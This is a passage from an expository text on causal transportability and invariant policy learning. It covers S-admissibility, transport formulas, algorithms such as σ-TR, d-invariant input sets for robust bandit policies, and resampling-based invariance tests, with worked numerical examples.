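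The first line is the definition of the switch. The second follows from d-separation, because changing S makes no difference to Y once z and a are known. The third only shortens the notation. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) points out that S-admissibility follows directly from Rule 1 of the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(a). Pearl and Bareinboim call the result direct transport, because the source value is valid in the target without adjustment.

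Their 2011 definition conditions only on Z, and the 2014 version adds A. The addition makes no difference when Z precedes the action. But suppose Z is a blood marker that the treatment alters, and the marker's mechanism differs between two cities. Conditioning on Z opens the path S → Z ← A → Y, and conditioning on A as well blocks it, so without A the test would fail unnecessarily.

Medical researchers often express the same idea without a graph. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) assumes conditional exchangeability of study selection, which means that among people with the same treatment and covariates, outcomes have the same distribution in the source and target. A companion assumption, positivity, requires every covariate group in the target to have some chance of appearing in the source. Optimal-policy invariance does not require positivity because it covers only shared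 inputs, but computing an average for the whole target population does.

### The transport formula, with numbers

Averages usually do need adjustment, even when the effect within each group stays the same. If Z is S-admissible and precedes the action, the overall effect in the target is

P′(y | do(a)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(a), z) · P′(z).

The derivation splits the target effect by group, which gives Σ<sub>z</sub> P′(y | do(a), z) · P′(z | do(a)). Direct transport replaces the first factor with its source version. The second factor equals P′(z) because the action cannot change z, which precedes it. The formula therefore combines effects from a source experiment with group sizes observable in the target.

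Suppose a trial in Los Angeles tests a drug on young and old patients. New York has more old people but is otherwise the same. The selection node then points only at age, and age is S-admissible.

| | Recover without the drug | Recover with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Young patients, either city | 50% | 60% |
| Old patients, either city | 40% | 30% |
| Los Angeles overall (20% old) | 48% | 54% |
| New York overall (60% old) | 44% | 42% |

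The New York figure for the drug, calculated without a trial there, is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%. Applying the Los Angeles average directly would have given 54%.

The weights are different if the action changes Z. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a marker, such as cholesterol, that stands between a drug and a disease. If people in the target respond differently to the drug, the analyst has to weight the marker-specific effects by how common each marker level is among people who take it:

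P′(y | do(a)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(a), z) · P′(z | a).

This works only if no hidden cause affects both the marker and whether people take the drug. Otherwise the observed P′(z | a) partly reflects who chooses to take the drug.

### From equal effects to equal best rules

Now suppose that an agent sees inputs C, chooses an action A and receives a reward Y. If C is S-admissible, direct transport applies at every input value c that can occur in both environments, and taking expectations gives

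E′[Y | c, do(a)] = E[Y | c, do(a)] for every action a.

The graph test in the sensor example relied on this equality, which makes the same actions best at every shared input. The whole distribution of the reward is the same, not only its mean, so these actions are also best for a risk-averse agent that maximises some other function of the reward.

In the drug example, a doctor who knows each patient's age should treat the young and not the old in both cities. The rule's value differs, however, with a recovery rate of 56% in Los Angeles and 48% in New York, where more patients belong to the group with poorer prospects. The doctor needs only New York's age distribution to calculate its figure.

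The policy's inputs must themselves be S-admissible, even if some other set is. In the trial that recorded language skill but not age, suppose the cities differ only in how early people learn the language. The empty set is then S-admissible but language skill is not, because conditioning on it opens the path S → skill ← age → recovery. So adding an input can remove a guarantee. One response is to let the policy use only inputs that pass a test of this kind, an approach later researchers developed under the name d-invariant sets.

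The argument also assumes that the agent may respond to each input separately. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026), which builds learning algorithms on transportability theory, states this condition. If only the distribution of inputs changes, the best policy stays the same when policies can depend on the input in any way, but it may change when policies are restricted. For example, a hospital that has to treat all ages alike should give the drug to everyone in Los Angeles (54% against 48%) and to nobody in New York (44% against 42%).

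Liao and colleagues warn that when an input is rare in the source and common in the target, the best action for it may be hard to learn from source data, even though that action is the same in both environments.

### When no S-admissible set exists

A target effect can sometimes be determined without an S-admissible set. Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal quantity transportable if the source experiments and the records from both environments together determine it for all models that fit the selection diagram. Sometimes the target records alone are enough. In other cases the analyst has to split an effect into several pieces and estimate each from whichever environment has the data for it.

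The smallest diagram in which the effect of an action A on an outcome Y can't be transported has the edges A → Y, A ↔ Y and S → Y. The source experiment doesn't identify the effect in the target because the mechanism that produces Y may differ between the two environments (S → Y). The target records don't identify it either, because a hidden cause affects both A and Y (A ↔ Y).

Pearl and Bareinboim's 2011 recipe for combining pieces misses some transportable effects. *Transportability of Causal Effects* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gave a necessary and sufficient condition for transportability. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) added an algorithm that returns a formula if one exists and otherwise finds a structure in the graph that makes transport impossible.

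### Policies that react to what the agent sees

These results concern do(a), which sets the action to one fixed value for everyone. A policy such as "treat the young and not the old", under which the action depends on inputs, is called a soft intervention. *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) extended the theory to such policies and to source data generated under other policies.

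They begin by reducing the new problem to the old one. For a single action with inputs C, the outcome distribution under policy π in the target is

P′(y; π) = Σ<sub>c,a</sub> P′(y, c | do(a)) · π(a | c).

The policy's designer already knows π, so only the other factor has to come from data. That factor is the joint distribution of the outcome and the inputs, since a policy's success depends on which patients get which treatment. In the general version, it also includes every other variable that influences the outcome once the policy is in place. Correa and Bareinboim prove that the policy's effect is transportable if and only if this joint distribution is.

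A policy's effect can be harder to transport than the effects of the fixed actions it chooses between. One example is a housing-loan policy that sets the share of a property's price a borrower may borrow, based on the property and the borrower's credit history. With the data available in one version of the example, the graph does not rule out computing the effect of a fixed share, but the policy's effect is not transportable. The language-skill trial has the same problem if a hidden cause also influences who gets treated in the target. Average recovery under each treatment carries over, but the value of a rule that assigns treatment based on skill also depends on how recovery varies with skill in New York.

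In another of their examples, a hospital is designing a protocol for two treatments, A<sub>1</sub> and then A<sub>2</sub>. A secondary condition Z may appear in between, and the choice of A<sub>2</sub> can depend on it. Two other hospitals have run controlled studies under protocols of their own. Patients at hospital 1 differ in how they survive, and patients at hospital 2 differ in how the secondary condition arises. The new protocol's effect on survival Y is nevertheless computable:

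P′(y; π) = Σ P<sub>2</sub>(y | a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>) · P<sub>1</sub>(z | a<sub>1</sub>) · π(a<sub>2</sub> | a<sub>1</sub>, z) · π(a<sub>1</sub>),

where the sum runs over a<sub>1</sub>, z and a<sub>2</sub>. Survival comes from hospital 2, where its mechanism matches the target's, and the secondary condition comes from hospital 1 for the same reason. The new protocol supplies the other two factors. No one has ever followed this protocol, and neither hospital's study would be enough alone.

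Correa and Bareinboim's algorithm, σ-TR, breaks the target distribution into the smallest factors the diagram allows, then looks for a dataset from which it can compute each one. A dataset cannot be used for a factor if any variable in the factor has a different mechanism in the dataset's environment than in the target, if experimenters intervened on any of those variables, or if hidden common causes link the factor to other variables in a way that prevents the algorithm from isolating it. The running time grows with the fourth power of the number of variables and linearly with the number of datasets.

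σ-TR is provably complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists. If it fails, there are models consistent with the diagram and all the available data in which the policy would have different effects in the target. More data of the same kinds wouldn't help, so the analyst would need a new experiment or an assumption that the diagram doesn't express.

*On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) identifies a weakness in the completeness proof for fixed actions that Lee, Correa and Bareinboim published in 2020. The proof uses models in which some combinations of observed values never occur, and those models need replacing if the theorem is to cover environments where every combination is possible. The criticism doesn't mention soft interventions, but the same question arises for Correa and Bareinboim's theorem about them, because they show that their failure condition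 is equivalent to the graph structure used in the 2020 proof. This weakness doesn't affect the formulas that the algorithm returns.

### Computing a value and keeping the best action

Completeness here is about finding a formula for a policy's value in the target. Whether such a formula exists doesn't determine whether the source's best policy is still best there.

In Pearl and Bareinboim's diagram A → Y ← S, with no hidden common cause, an analyst can compute the value of every policy in the new environment, but the best action there can differ from the best action in the old one. Suppose a Los Angeles trial finds that 70% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it. In New York, where the drug may work differently, records show 40% recovery among people who took the drug and 60% among those who didn't. Because no hidden factor affects both taking the drug and recovery, the New York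 records give the true effects, and the best action there is to withhold the drug. The best action also changed for the hospital that had to treat all ages alike, but its analyst needed the Los Angeles trial to compute the New York values.

For the opposite case, take a drug that never prevents a recovery and helps at least some patients in both environments. Patients who would benefit may be more likely to get it, for reasons that nobody recorded, and the mix of patients may differ between the source and the target. The diagram then contains the smallest non-transportable graph. (The changed mix also puts a selection node on treatment, which is harmless once a new policy is in place.) Suppose the target's records cover 100 patients:

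- 50 received the drug, and 30 of them recovered;
- 50 did not receive it, and 10 of them recovered.

If everyone had received the drug, the 30 who recovered with it would still have recovered, and so would the 10 who recovered without it, because the drug never prevents a recovery. The 20 who took it and stayed ill would still be ill. The 40 who stayed ill without it might or might not have recovered, so the recovery rate from treating everyone could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. By the same reasoning, the rate from treating nobody is between 10% and 40%. A source trial can't narrow these ranges, since the patients may be different. But treating everyone is the best policy in both environments, because the drug helps some people and harms no one.

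That conclusion depends on the no-harm assumption, which the arrows in the diagram do not express. Pearl and Bareinboim call their graphical results a worst-case analysis because the theory allows any variable to alter the effect of any other. They note that an analyst who can rule out some interactions, or who knows that an effect always goes in one direction, can transport more than the graph alone permits.

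*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* rules out an interaction in this way. In its opening example, the environment e is either 1 or −1, X is an observed input, U is a hidden one and T is a treatment that is either 0 or 1. The mechanisms are

X = eU + noise,
Y = 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + noise,

where U and both noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The environment changes the reward directly and also changes what X reveals about U. At X = 1, the expected reward without treatment is 3.5 in one environment and −1.5 in the other. Treatment adds 1 + X = 2 in both, so the expected rewards with treatment are 5.5 and 0.5. The best rule is to treat whenever X is above −1, whichever environment the agent is in.

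Without reward records from the second environment, an analyst cannot compute the value of that rule there, but can still be sure it is the best rule based on X. With those records, the analyst could also compute the value, because past treatment in this example depended only on X and chance. Whether the value can be computed therefore depends on the data as well as the diagram.

The conditions in these examples differ in strength. S-admissibility makes the entire reward distribution for each input and action the same in both environments. The additive example satisfies only effect-invariance, where the difference in expected reward between any two actions is the same in both environments. The best rule stays the same even if those differences change, as long as the order of the actions doesn't. If a drug raises recovery by 30 percentage points in one city and by 2 in another, giving it is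 the right choice in both.

Only the top-ranked action has to stay the same. Suppose three drugs have recovery rates of 70%, 50% and 40% in the source, and 45%, 20% and 30% in the target. Every effect has changed and the second and third drugs have swapped places, but the first drug is still best.

*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* calls this weakest condition argmax-invariance and mentions it as an alternative to effect-invariance. Argmax-invariance keeps the best treatment the same, but it is too weak to prove the paper's guarantees for unseen environments. One guarantee is that, if the environments vary enough, the best policy using only effect-invariant inputs has the highest worst-case reward of any policy.

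## Policies restricted to stable inputs, 2021 to 2022

If some of an agent's inputs fail the graph test, the agent can ignore them. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Sorawit Saengkyongam, Nikolaj Thams, Jonas Peters and Niklas Pfister developed this idea into a theory of policies restricted to stable inputs. They also changed the goal to finding the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of many environments, some of which the agent has never seen.

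### One decision in many environments

A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which an agent sees some inputs, picks one of a finite number of actions and receives a reward. The next round starts afresh, so actions have no lasting effects. In the multi-environment version each round takes place in some environment e and follows four equations:

U = s<sub>e</sub>(X, U, noise)
X = h<sub>e</sub>(X, U, noise)
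A = g<sub>π</sub>(X, noise)
R = f(X, U, A, noise)

X stands for all the observed inputs, U for all the hidden variables, A for the action and R for the reward. X and U appear on both sides because one input or hidden variable may influence another, though the diagram has no cycles. The four noise terms are independent.

As the subscripts show, an environment can alter the mechanisms of the inputs and the hidden variables (h and s), but the reward mechanism f is the same everywhere. The relation between the reward and what the agent sees can still change, because the agent doesn't see U and has to average over it.

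The diagram includes an environment node e, with an arrow to every input or hidden variable whose mechanism varies. It works like a selection node, except that it has a value for every environment, including unseen ones. The theory assumes that every input value can occur in every environment, and that whoever chose the actions in the training data saw only X. The second assumption rules out the clinic's problem, where doctors acted on something missing from the records. The hidden variables here link the inputs to the reward.

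The aim is to maximise the robust value of a policy π,

V(π) = min<sub>e</sub> E<sub>e</sub>[R; π],

which is its expected reward in whichever environment suits it least.

### Which inputs are stable

A set S of inputs is d-invariant if it d-separates the environment node from the reward in the diagram where only the inputs in S have arrows into the action. A d-invariant policy uses only inputs from such a set. The definition is close to S-admissibility but covers all the environments at once.

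The paper's main example has one hidden variable, two inputs and two actions:

U = noise
X<sub>1</sub> = γ<sub>e</sub>U + noise
X<sub>2</sub> = α<sub>e</sub> + noise
R = β<sub>1</sub>X<sub>2</sub> + U + noise if A = 0
R = β<sub>2</sub>X<sub>2</sub> − U + noise if A = 1

The environment e sets γ, which controls what the agent can infer about U from X<sub>1</sub>, and α, the average of X<sub>2</sub>. Two paths from e to the reward R bypass the action. Knowing X<sub>2</sub> blocks e → X<sub>2</sub> → R. The other path, e → X<sub>1</sub> ← U → R, has a collider at X<sub>1</sub> and stays blocked as long as the agent doesn't read X<sub>1</sub>. The set {X<sub>2</sub>} is therefore d-invariant, but any set containing X<sub>1</sub> is not. The empty set is not d-invariant either, because it leaves the path through X<sub>2</sub> open.

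The example also shows why the definition removes the other arrows into the action. If an old policy used X<sub>1</sub>, it would open a third path, e → X<sub>1</sub> → A → R, and {X<sub>2</sub>} would seem to fail. But this path exists only because of the old policy, and a new policy that does not use X<sub>1</sub> removes it.

An input can share a hidden cause with the reward and still be stable. Saengkyongam and colleagues add a third input X<sub>3</sub>, which U influences but the environment does not. The set {X<sub>2</sub>, X<sub>3</sub>} is d-invariant, so the agent may use X<sub>3</sub> as evidence about U.

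Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) found that such clues can help with prediction. Their paper, *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, studies forecasts that people may try to influence, such as an insurer's estimate of a driver's risk. One experiment used a light tunnel, a device that shines coloured light past sensors at three positions. The task was to predict a yes-or-no variable computed from a sensor at the first position while an opponent could interfere with the sensors at the third. The sensors' readings were still correlated after accounting for the colour settings, which suggests a hidden common cause such as background light. Without such a cause, the sensors at the second position would add nothing to a prediction based on the settings. When the diagram includes one, those sensors belong in the stable set, and predictors that used them had a lower error than one that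 used the settings alone.

In the earlier sensor example, where the agent tries to match a hidden state, suppose the sensor's accuracy q changes. The only d-invariant set is the empty set, so a d-invariant policy must choose its action without using any observations. If the probability p of the hidden state changes instead, there is no d-invariant set at all, because the agent cannot block the path e → U → R. Restricting a policy's inputs can therefore handle an unstable observation by discarding it, but it does not help when the distribution of a hidden cause of the reward changes.

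### What reading the unstable input gains and loses

Suppose that all the noise terms in the main example are normally distributed with variance 1 and that β<sub>1</sub> = β<sub>2</sub> = β. Then X<sub>2</sub> adds the same amount to the reward whichever action the agent takes. U averages zero, so every policy that ignores X<sub>1</sub> has an average reward of βα.

In the training environment γ = 1, so the expected value of U given X<sub>1</sub> = x, which is γx/(γ² + 1), equals x/2. Action 0 adds U to the reward and action 1 subtracts it, so the best rule is to choose 0 when X<sub>1</sub> is positive and 1 when it is negative. This rule adds E|X<sub>1</sub>|/2 to the expected reward. Since X<sub>1</sub> has variance 2, its average absolute value is 2/√π, and the gain is 1/√π, or about 0.564.

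Now move the agent to an environment where γ = −1. The inputs have the same distribution as before, but a positive X<sub>1</sub> now suggests a negative U. The trained rule picks the wrong action more often than the right one and loses 0.564 compared with ignoring X<sub>1</sub>. More generally, the rule's gain is √(2/π) · γ/√(γ² + 1):

| γ in the new environment | Gain of the rule trained at γ = 1 | Gain from ignoring X<sub>1</sub> | Gain of the best rule there |
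|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.714 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.564 | 0 | 0.564 |

When the betas are equal, every policy based on X<sub>2</sub> earns the same. With β<sub>1</sub> = 1, β<sub>2</sub> = −1 and α = 0, the choice of policy matters. The best rule based on X<sub>2</sub> alone then chooses action 0 when X<sub>2</sub> is positive, and earns 0.798 for any γ. At γ = 1, the best rule that uses both inputs chooses action 0 when X<sub>2</sub> + X<sub>1</sub>/2 is positive, and earns 0.977. The same rule earns 0.326 at γ = −1. Compared with the rule based on X<sub>2</sub> alone, it earns 0.179 more at γ = 1 and 0.472 less at γ = −1.

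### The best policy within a restricted class

Lemma 1 in *Invariant Policy Learning* shows that if S is d-invariant and a policy uses only the inputs in S, then the policy's expected reward given those inputs is the same in every environment. The proof temporarily treats the environment as a random variable. d-separation then implies that the reward is independent of the environment given S, and conditioning on a particular environment recovers the original model.

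The lemma also applies to a policy that always takes the same action, since such a policy uses no inputs. As with S-admissible inputs, the best actions at each value of the stable inputs are therefore the same in every environment. Every value can occur in every environment, so the best policies based on S are also the same in all of them. This means that a policy that is best among those based on S in the training environments is also best among them in the worst case over all environments (Proposition 1).

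This is optimal-policy invariance for an agent that sees only S. The best policy can still change for an agent that sees everything. In the example with equal betas, an agent that sees both inputs should choose action 0 for positive X<sub>1</sub> when γ = 1 and for negative X<sub>1</sub> when γ = −1, so its best policy reverses even though {X<sub>2</sub>} is d-invariant in both cases. Discarding X<sub>1</sub> creates a different decision problem, whose solution is stable but may in every environment yield less reward than the best policy for the original problem.

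The best policy can stay the same even when an input is unstable. When β<sub>1</sub> = β<sub>2</sub>, the policy based on the sign of X<sub>1</sub> is optimal for every positive γ, although X<sub>1</sub> fails the graph test. When β<sub>1</sub> = 1 and β<sub>2</sub> = −1, the best policy changes with γ because it gives X<sub>1</sub> a weight of γ/(γ² + 1), which is 0.5 at γ = 1 and 0.4 at γ = 0.5.

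The restriction to stable inputs is unnecessary if no relevant variable is hidden, so that the full set of inputs d-separates the environment from the reward. The class of policies based on stable inputs then includes every policy, and the unrestricted optimum is the same in every environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that an analyst can pool the training data and find the best policy in the usual way. Enough data from a single environment would also suffice. If the analyst's estimate of each action's expected reward is off by at most c at every input, the resulting policy's robust value is at most 2c below the best possible. Some hidden variables are harmless here. For example, a variable that affects only the reward adds noise but doesn't change the information the inputs provide.

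### Choosing between stable sets

A problem may have several d-invariant sets. Proposition 1 extends to a comparison between them under the further assumption that every hidden variable has an arrow to the reward. One d-invariant set then contains all the others. It excludes every input that the environment alters and that shares a hidden cause with the reward, along with everything downstream of such inputs. Extra information can't hurt an agent that uses it correctly, so the best policy based on this largest set does at least as well as any other d-invariant policy in every environment.

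Without this assumption there may be no largest set. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example with four inputs and two hidden variables that influence only the inputs. The pairs {X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>4</sub>} and {X<sub>2</sub>, X<sub>3</sub>} are both d-invariant, but no set of three or more inputs is. The best policy using each pair is the same in every environment, but its expected reward depends on how common the input values are. This can change between environments, so one pair may be better in training and the other in the target.

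*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) proposes a way to choose among stable sets for prediction problems. For each set, the method searches over the ways the changeable variables could behave and estimates the worst resulting error. It then picks the set with the lowest estimate, which need not be the one with the lowest error on validation data. To shorten the search, it uses d-separation to group sets that must have the same worst-case error.

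### When a stable policy is the best in the worst case

The first of Theorem 1's two parts requires only that a d-invariant set exists. It guarantees that in every environment the best d-invariant policy from training earns at least as much as any policy that always takes the same action. With β<sub>1</sub> = 1 and β<sub>2</sub> = −1, for example, always choosing action 0 earns α. The rule based on X<sub>2</sub> earns more in both cases, 0.80 when α = 0 and 2.02 when α = 2. Policies that use unstable inputs have no such guarantee. In the example with equal betas, the rule based on X<sub>1</sub> did worse at γ = −1 than either fixed action.

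According to the second part, no policy, even one that uses unstable inputs, has a higher robust value than the best d-invariant policy. This result requires the assumption about hidden variables and another about the range of environments.

In a confounding-removing environment, the unstable inputs are independent of the hidden variables. In the main example this means γ = 0, so X<sub>1</sub> is pure noise. Every environment is assumed to have a confounding-removing counterpart with the same distribution of inputs.

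The proof compares any policy π that reads unstable inputs with the best stable policy, in any environment e and its counterpart f. In f, the unstable inputs carry no information about the reward beyond what the stable inputs carry. They only randomise π's choices, so π can't beat the best stable policy there. The best stable policy has the same expected reward in f as in e, because its inputs have the same distribution in both. So for every environment e, π's expected reward in f is no higher than the best stable policy's in e. The worst case for π therefore can't be better than the worst case for the stable policy.

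The matching distributions matter because, without them, a rule that uses an unstable input can have the higher robust value. Let β<sub>1</sub> = β<sub>2</sub> = 1 and suppose there are only two environments, one with γ = 1 and α = 0, the other with γ = −1 and α = 10. The rule based on the sign of X<sub>1</sub> earns 0.564 in the first and 9.436 in the second, while ignoring X<sub>1</sub> earns 0 and 10. The unstable rule has the higher robust value because its losses occur where rewards are high anyway. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* avoids such comparisons by using a worst-case measure that covers only environments with the target's distribution of inputs and subtracts what a fixed baseline action would earn in each.

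On the other hand, the assumption that both environments have the same distribution of inputs is stronger than the proof needs. When γ falls from 1 to 0, the variance of X<sub>1</sub> falls from 2 to 1 unless its noise grows to compensate, so the input distributions differ. But the proof uses only the distribution of the stable inputs, here X<sub>2</sub>, which doesn't change. The corresponding assumption in Kühne and colleagues' work on prediction requires only the distribution of the stable inputs to match.

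An environment that removes confounding isn't always necessary either. Suppose the possible environments are γ = 1 and γ = −1, with the same α. Whatever a policy gains in one environment by using X<sub>1</sub> as a clue to U, it loses in the other. Its average value over the two can't exceed the value of the best stable policy, so its worst case can't either.

Having the best worst-case value may still be a weak reason to choose a policy, because other policies can tie. In the sensor example with p = 0.5, suppose the sensor's accuracy q can be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. At q = 0.5 the reading is independent of the hidden state, and the sensor reads 1 with probability 0.5 whatever q is, so the theorem's assumptions hold exactly. A policy that ignores the sensor earns 0.5 in every environment, and no policy has a higher robust value. But following the sensor earns q, so it has the same robust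 value and does better in every environment except the worst. Ignoring the sensor has an advantage only if q can fall below 0.5.

### The price of dropping an input

If shifts are mild, discarding an unstable input gives up reward for protection the agent doesn't need. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes a case in which the coefficients linking two unstable inputs to a hidden variable always lie between 0.9 and 1. These inputs are useful in every environment, so a policy should use them. Likewise, in the example with equal betas, if γ stays between 0.9 and 1, the rule based on X<sub>1</sub> always gains at least 0.534, while a stable policy gains nothing.

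*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes this as a trade-off between stability and average performance, in which the right amount of stability depends on how much one fears large shifts. Simulations by Kühne and colleagues show the same pattern. A predictor that used every variable did well when the opponent could make only small changes, but its error rose sharply as the permitted changes grew. The stable predictors' error stayed constant in a linear model and nearly constant in a nonlinear one.

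Using only stable inputs can also greatly reduce accuracy when the environment can change one input drastically but can only slightly weaken another's ability to predict the outcome. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which the hidden quantity Y is a fair coin and the environment controls how an input X<sub>2</sub> responds to Y. A second input X<sub>1</sub> equals Y when X<sub>2</sub> = 0, but differs from Y at random with probability p below one half when X<sub>2</sub> = 1. Both inputs are unstable by the graph test, X<sub>1</sub> because it lies downstream of X<sub>2</sub>. The stable prediction is therefore always 50%, with an average squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses X<sub>1</sub> has an average squared error of at most p(1 − p) in every environment, or 0.09 if p = 0.1.

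The example also applies to decisions. If an agent earns 1 for guessing Y correctly, copying X<sub>1</sub> earns at least 0.9 whatever the environment does to X<sub>2</sub>, while a stable policy earns 0.5. Theorem 1 doesn't apply, because no environment can make X<sub>1</sub> independent of Y. *Invariant Policy Learning* claims that the theorem's assumption about environments holds whenever they include arbitrary interventions on the inputs that e points to. This example is an exception, because e points only to X<sub>2</sub> and no intervention on X<sub>2</sub> breaks the link from Y to X<sub>1</sub>.

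A method that protects against the wrong shifts can do worse than one with no protection. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) compares methods for predicting one gene's activity from that of others. Two methods designed to withstand the kinds of shift seen in training did best when the test data shifted in the same directions, but did worse than ordinary regression once some of the shifts took new directions. A d-invariant set has to be stable in all environments, including unseen ones, so its guarantee likewise fails if the environment node is missing an arrow.

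An analyst who can bound the shifts does not have to drop inputs. In *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025) keep the inputs and set a plausible range for each uncertain coefficient, for instance by fitting the same equations to data from different cities. They then compute the policy with the best worst-case performance within those ranges. Many earlier robust methods allow for every distribution within some distance of the training data. Those distributions can include impossible values, such as negative ages, which can make the resulting policies overly cautious.

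Avery and colleagues model only observed variables and assume that the direct causes of each uncertain variable are known, so a hidden common cause such as U would need additional modelling. In the example with equal betas, if γ is known to lie between 0.5 and 2, the best policy is to follow the sign of X<sub>1</sub>, which gains at least 0.357. If γ could also be −1, no policy can guarantee a gain.

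## Checking invariance from data when the diagram is unknown, 2020 to 2026

The graph test can identify the unstable inputs an agent should drop, but it needs a diagram that includes every relevant hidden cause, and few hospitals have one. *Invariant Policy Learning* therefore looks for stable inputs in records from several environments. A set of inputs is unstable if its relation to the reward differs between environments, and may be stable if the relation is the same in all of them. However, the records were collected under an old policy, which can make a stable input look unstable.

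### How an old policy distorts the comparison

In the earlier example with equal betas, action 0 adds the hidden variable U to the reward and action 1 subtracts it. The input X<sub>2</sub> is stable, but X<sub>1</sub> indicates U in opposite directions when γ = 1 and when γ = −1. Suppose the old policy chose action 0 with probability 0.9 when X<sub>1</sub> was positive, and action 1 with probability 0.9 when X<sub>1</sub> was negative.

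This policy usually chose well where γ = 1 and badly where γ = −1, so its average reward at X<sub>2</sub> = x was βx + 0.45 in the first environment and βx − 0.45 in the second. An analyst who compared the two logs would wrongly conclude that X<sub>2</sub> is unstable, because the old policy's use of X<sub>1</sub> opened the path e → X<sub>1</sub> → A → R.

Looking at each action separately doesn't help. Among the cases where the old policy chose action 0, the averages are again βx + 0.45 and βx − 0.45. X<sub>1</sub> is a collider on the path e → X<sub>1</sub> ← U → R, and the action depends on X<sub>1</sub>, so conditioning on the action opens that path.

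### Resampling the log

The remedy is to draw a smaller log from the old one, so that it looks as if a policy using only the inputs under test had produced it. Saengkyongam and colleagues take the resampling method from a 2021 paper by Thams and colleagues. To test a set of inputs S, an analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a test policy that uses no inputs outside S, such as tossing a coin.
2. Weight each logged case by the probability of its action under the test policy, divided by the probability under the old policy.
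3. In each environment, draw a subsample without repeats, favouring cases with large weights.
4. Pool the subsamples and fit a model that predicts the reward from S. Each case's residual is its actual reward minus the predicted one.
5. Compare the residuals across environments. The paper uses the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the residuals and compares the average ranks.

In the example, a coin-tossing test policy gives a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, to actions the old policy favoured and 0.5/0.1, or 5, to the others. After resampling, the two actions are equally common at every value of X<sub>1</sub>. The average reward is then βx in both environments, so X<sub>2</sub> passes.

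Analysts often use such weights to correct an average directly, but the statistics in invariance tests are not weighted averages, so the method has to draw an actual sample, which leaves less data for the test. The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the subsample grows more slowly than the square root of the log's size, which is about 285 for a log of 81,000. In practice, a heuristic sets the subsample's size.

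### What the test can miss

In theory a single test policy is enough, because Proposition 2 of the paper states that a set invariant under one policy based on it is invariant under all such policies. But this depends on faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the diagram implies.

The running example shows how faithfulness can fail. Suppose an analyst tests the unstable set {X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>} on data in which a coin toss chose each action. The action adds U half the time and subtracts it the other half, so the reward given the two inputs has the same distribution at γ = 1 and γ = −1. No test on data from this policy can reject the set, however large the log.

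Always choosing action 0 removes the symmetry. At X<sub>1</sub> = 2, the average reward is βX<sub>2</sub> + 1 in one environment and βX<sub>2</sub> − 1 in the other. The residual test still misses this difference, because X<sub>1</sub> has no relation to the reward in the pooled data and the residuals have the same distribution in both environments. A test policy that chooses action 0 when X<sub>1</sub> is positive and action 1 otherwise reveals the difference, because the residuals then average +0.56 in one environment and −0.56 in the other.

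The choice of test policy therefore matters, and *Invariant Policy Learning* offers two approaches. The first splits the data, searches one half for the test policy that gives the smallest p-value, and runs the test on the other half. Without the split, the search would produce small p-values by chance. The second requires less computation. It tests each policy that always takes the same action and corrects for the number of tests. This detects differences that cancel out between actions, but not the one in the example, where the residuals also match under each action.

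Exact cancellations like this one are rare. In linear models, faithfulness holds with probability one if the coefficients come from a continuous distribution. Near-cancellations matter more in practice because they can make a test weak at any realistic sample size.

The method also assumes that the training environments are varied enough that any set invariant across them is invariant everywhere. If γ = 1 in every training hospital, X<sub>1</sub> will look stable. The analyst can't check this assumption with training data.

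### Searching for the best stable set

The full algorithm tests every possible set of inputs. For each set that passes, it estimates the best policy using only those inputs, and it returns the policy with the highest estimated reward. If no set passes, it returns nothing. To estimate the rewards, it fits a regression in which each case's weight is one divided by the old policy's probability of the logged action. (The formula in the paper's Lemma 2 leaves out a factor, the overall probability of the logged action given S, but the regression is correct without it.)

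With d inputs there are 2<sup>d</sup> sets, or 1,024 for ten inputs. For larger problems, Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest first discarding inputs that don't help predict the reward, or using a greedy search. The search starts with no inputs and adds or removes one at each step, choosing the resulting set with the highest reward among those that pass, or the one with the largest p-value if none do.

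A weak test is especially harmful in this algorithm. With too little data, unstable sets also pass, and the algorithm tends to choose one of them because unstable inputs often raise the reward in training.

### Simulations

Saengkyongam and colleagues simulated a version of the example with three actions. They drew γ and α for each environment from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. In the first experiment they told the learner which inputs were stable. They trained one policy on X<sub>2</sub> and another on both inputs, using 10,000 observations from either two or six environments. They then measured each policy's regret, its shortfall from the best policy for that environment, in many unseen environments.

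They plotted regret against how far the unseen environment's γ and α were from the training averages. The stable policy's regret stayed below a ceiling, but the other policy's did not, and the difference could be large in environments far from the training ones.

An exact calculation for two actions, with β<sub>1</sub> = 1, β<sub>2</sub> = −1, α = 0 and training at γ = 1, shows a similar pattern:

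| γ in the new environment | Regret using both inputs | Regret using X<sub>2</sub> only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| −3 | 1.31 | 0.30 |

The stable policy's regret can't exceed 0.80 for any γ and α, while the other policy's can grow without limit if both become large. Distance from the training environment is also a crude measure of danger. In the table, the environments γ = 3 and γ = −1 are equally far from the training environment, but using X<sub>1</sub> causes almost no regret in the first and a lot in the second.

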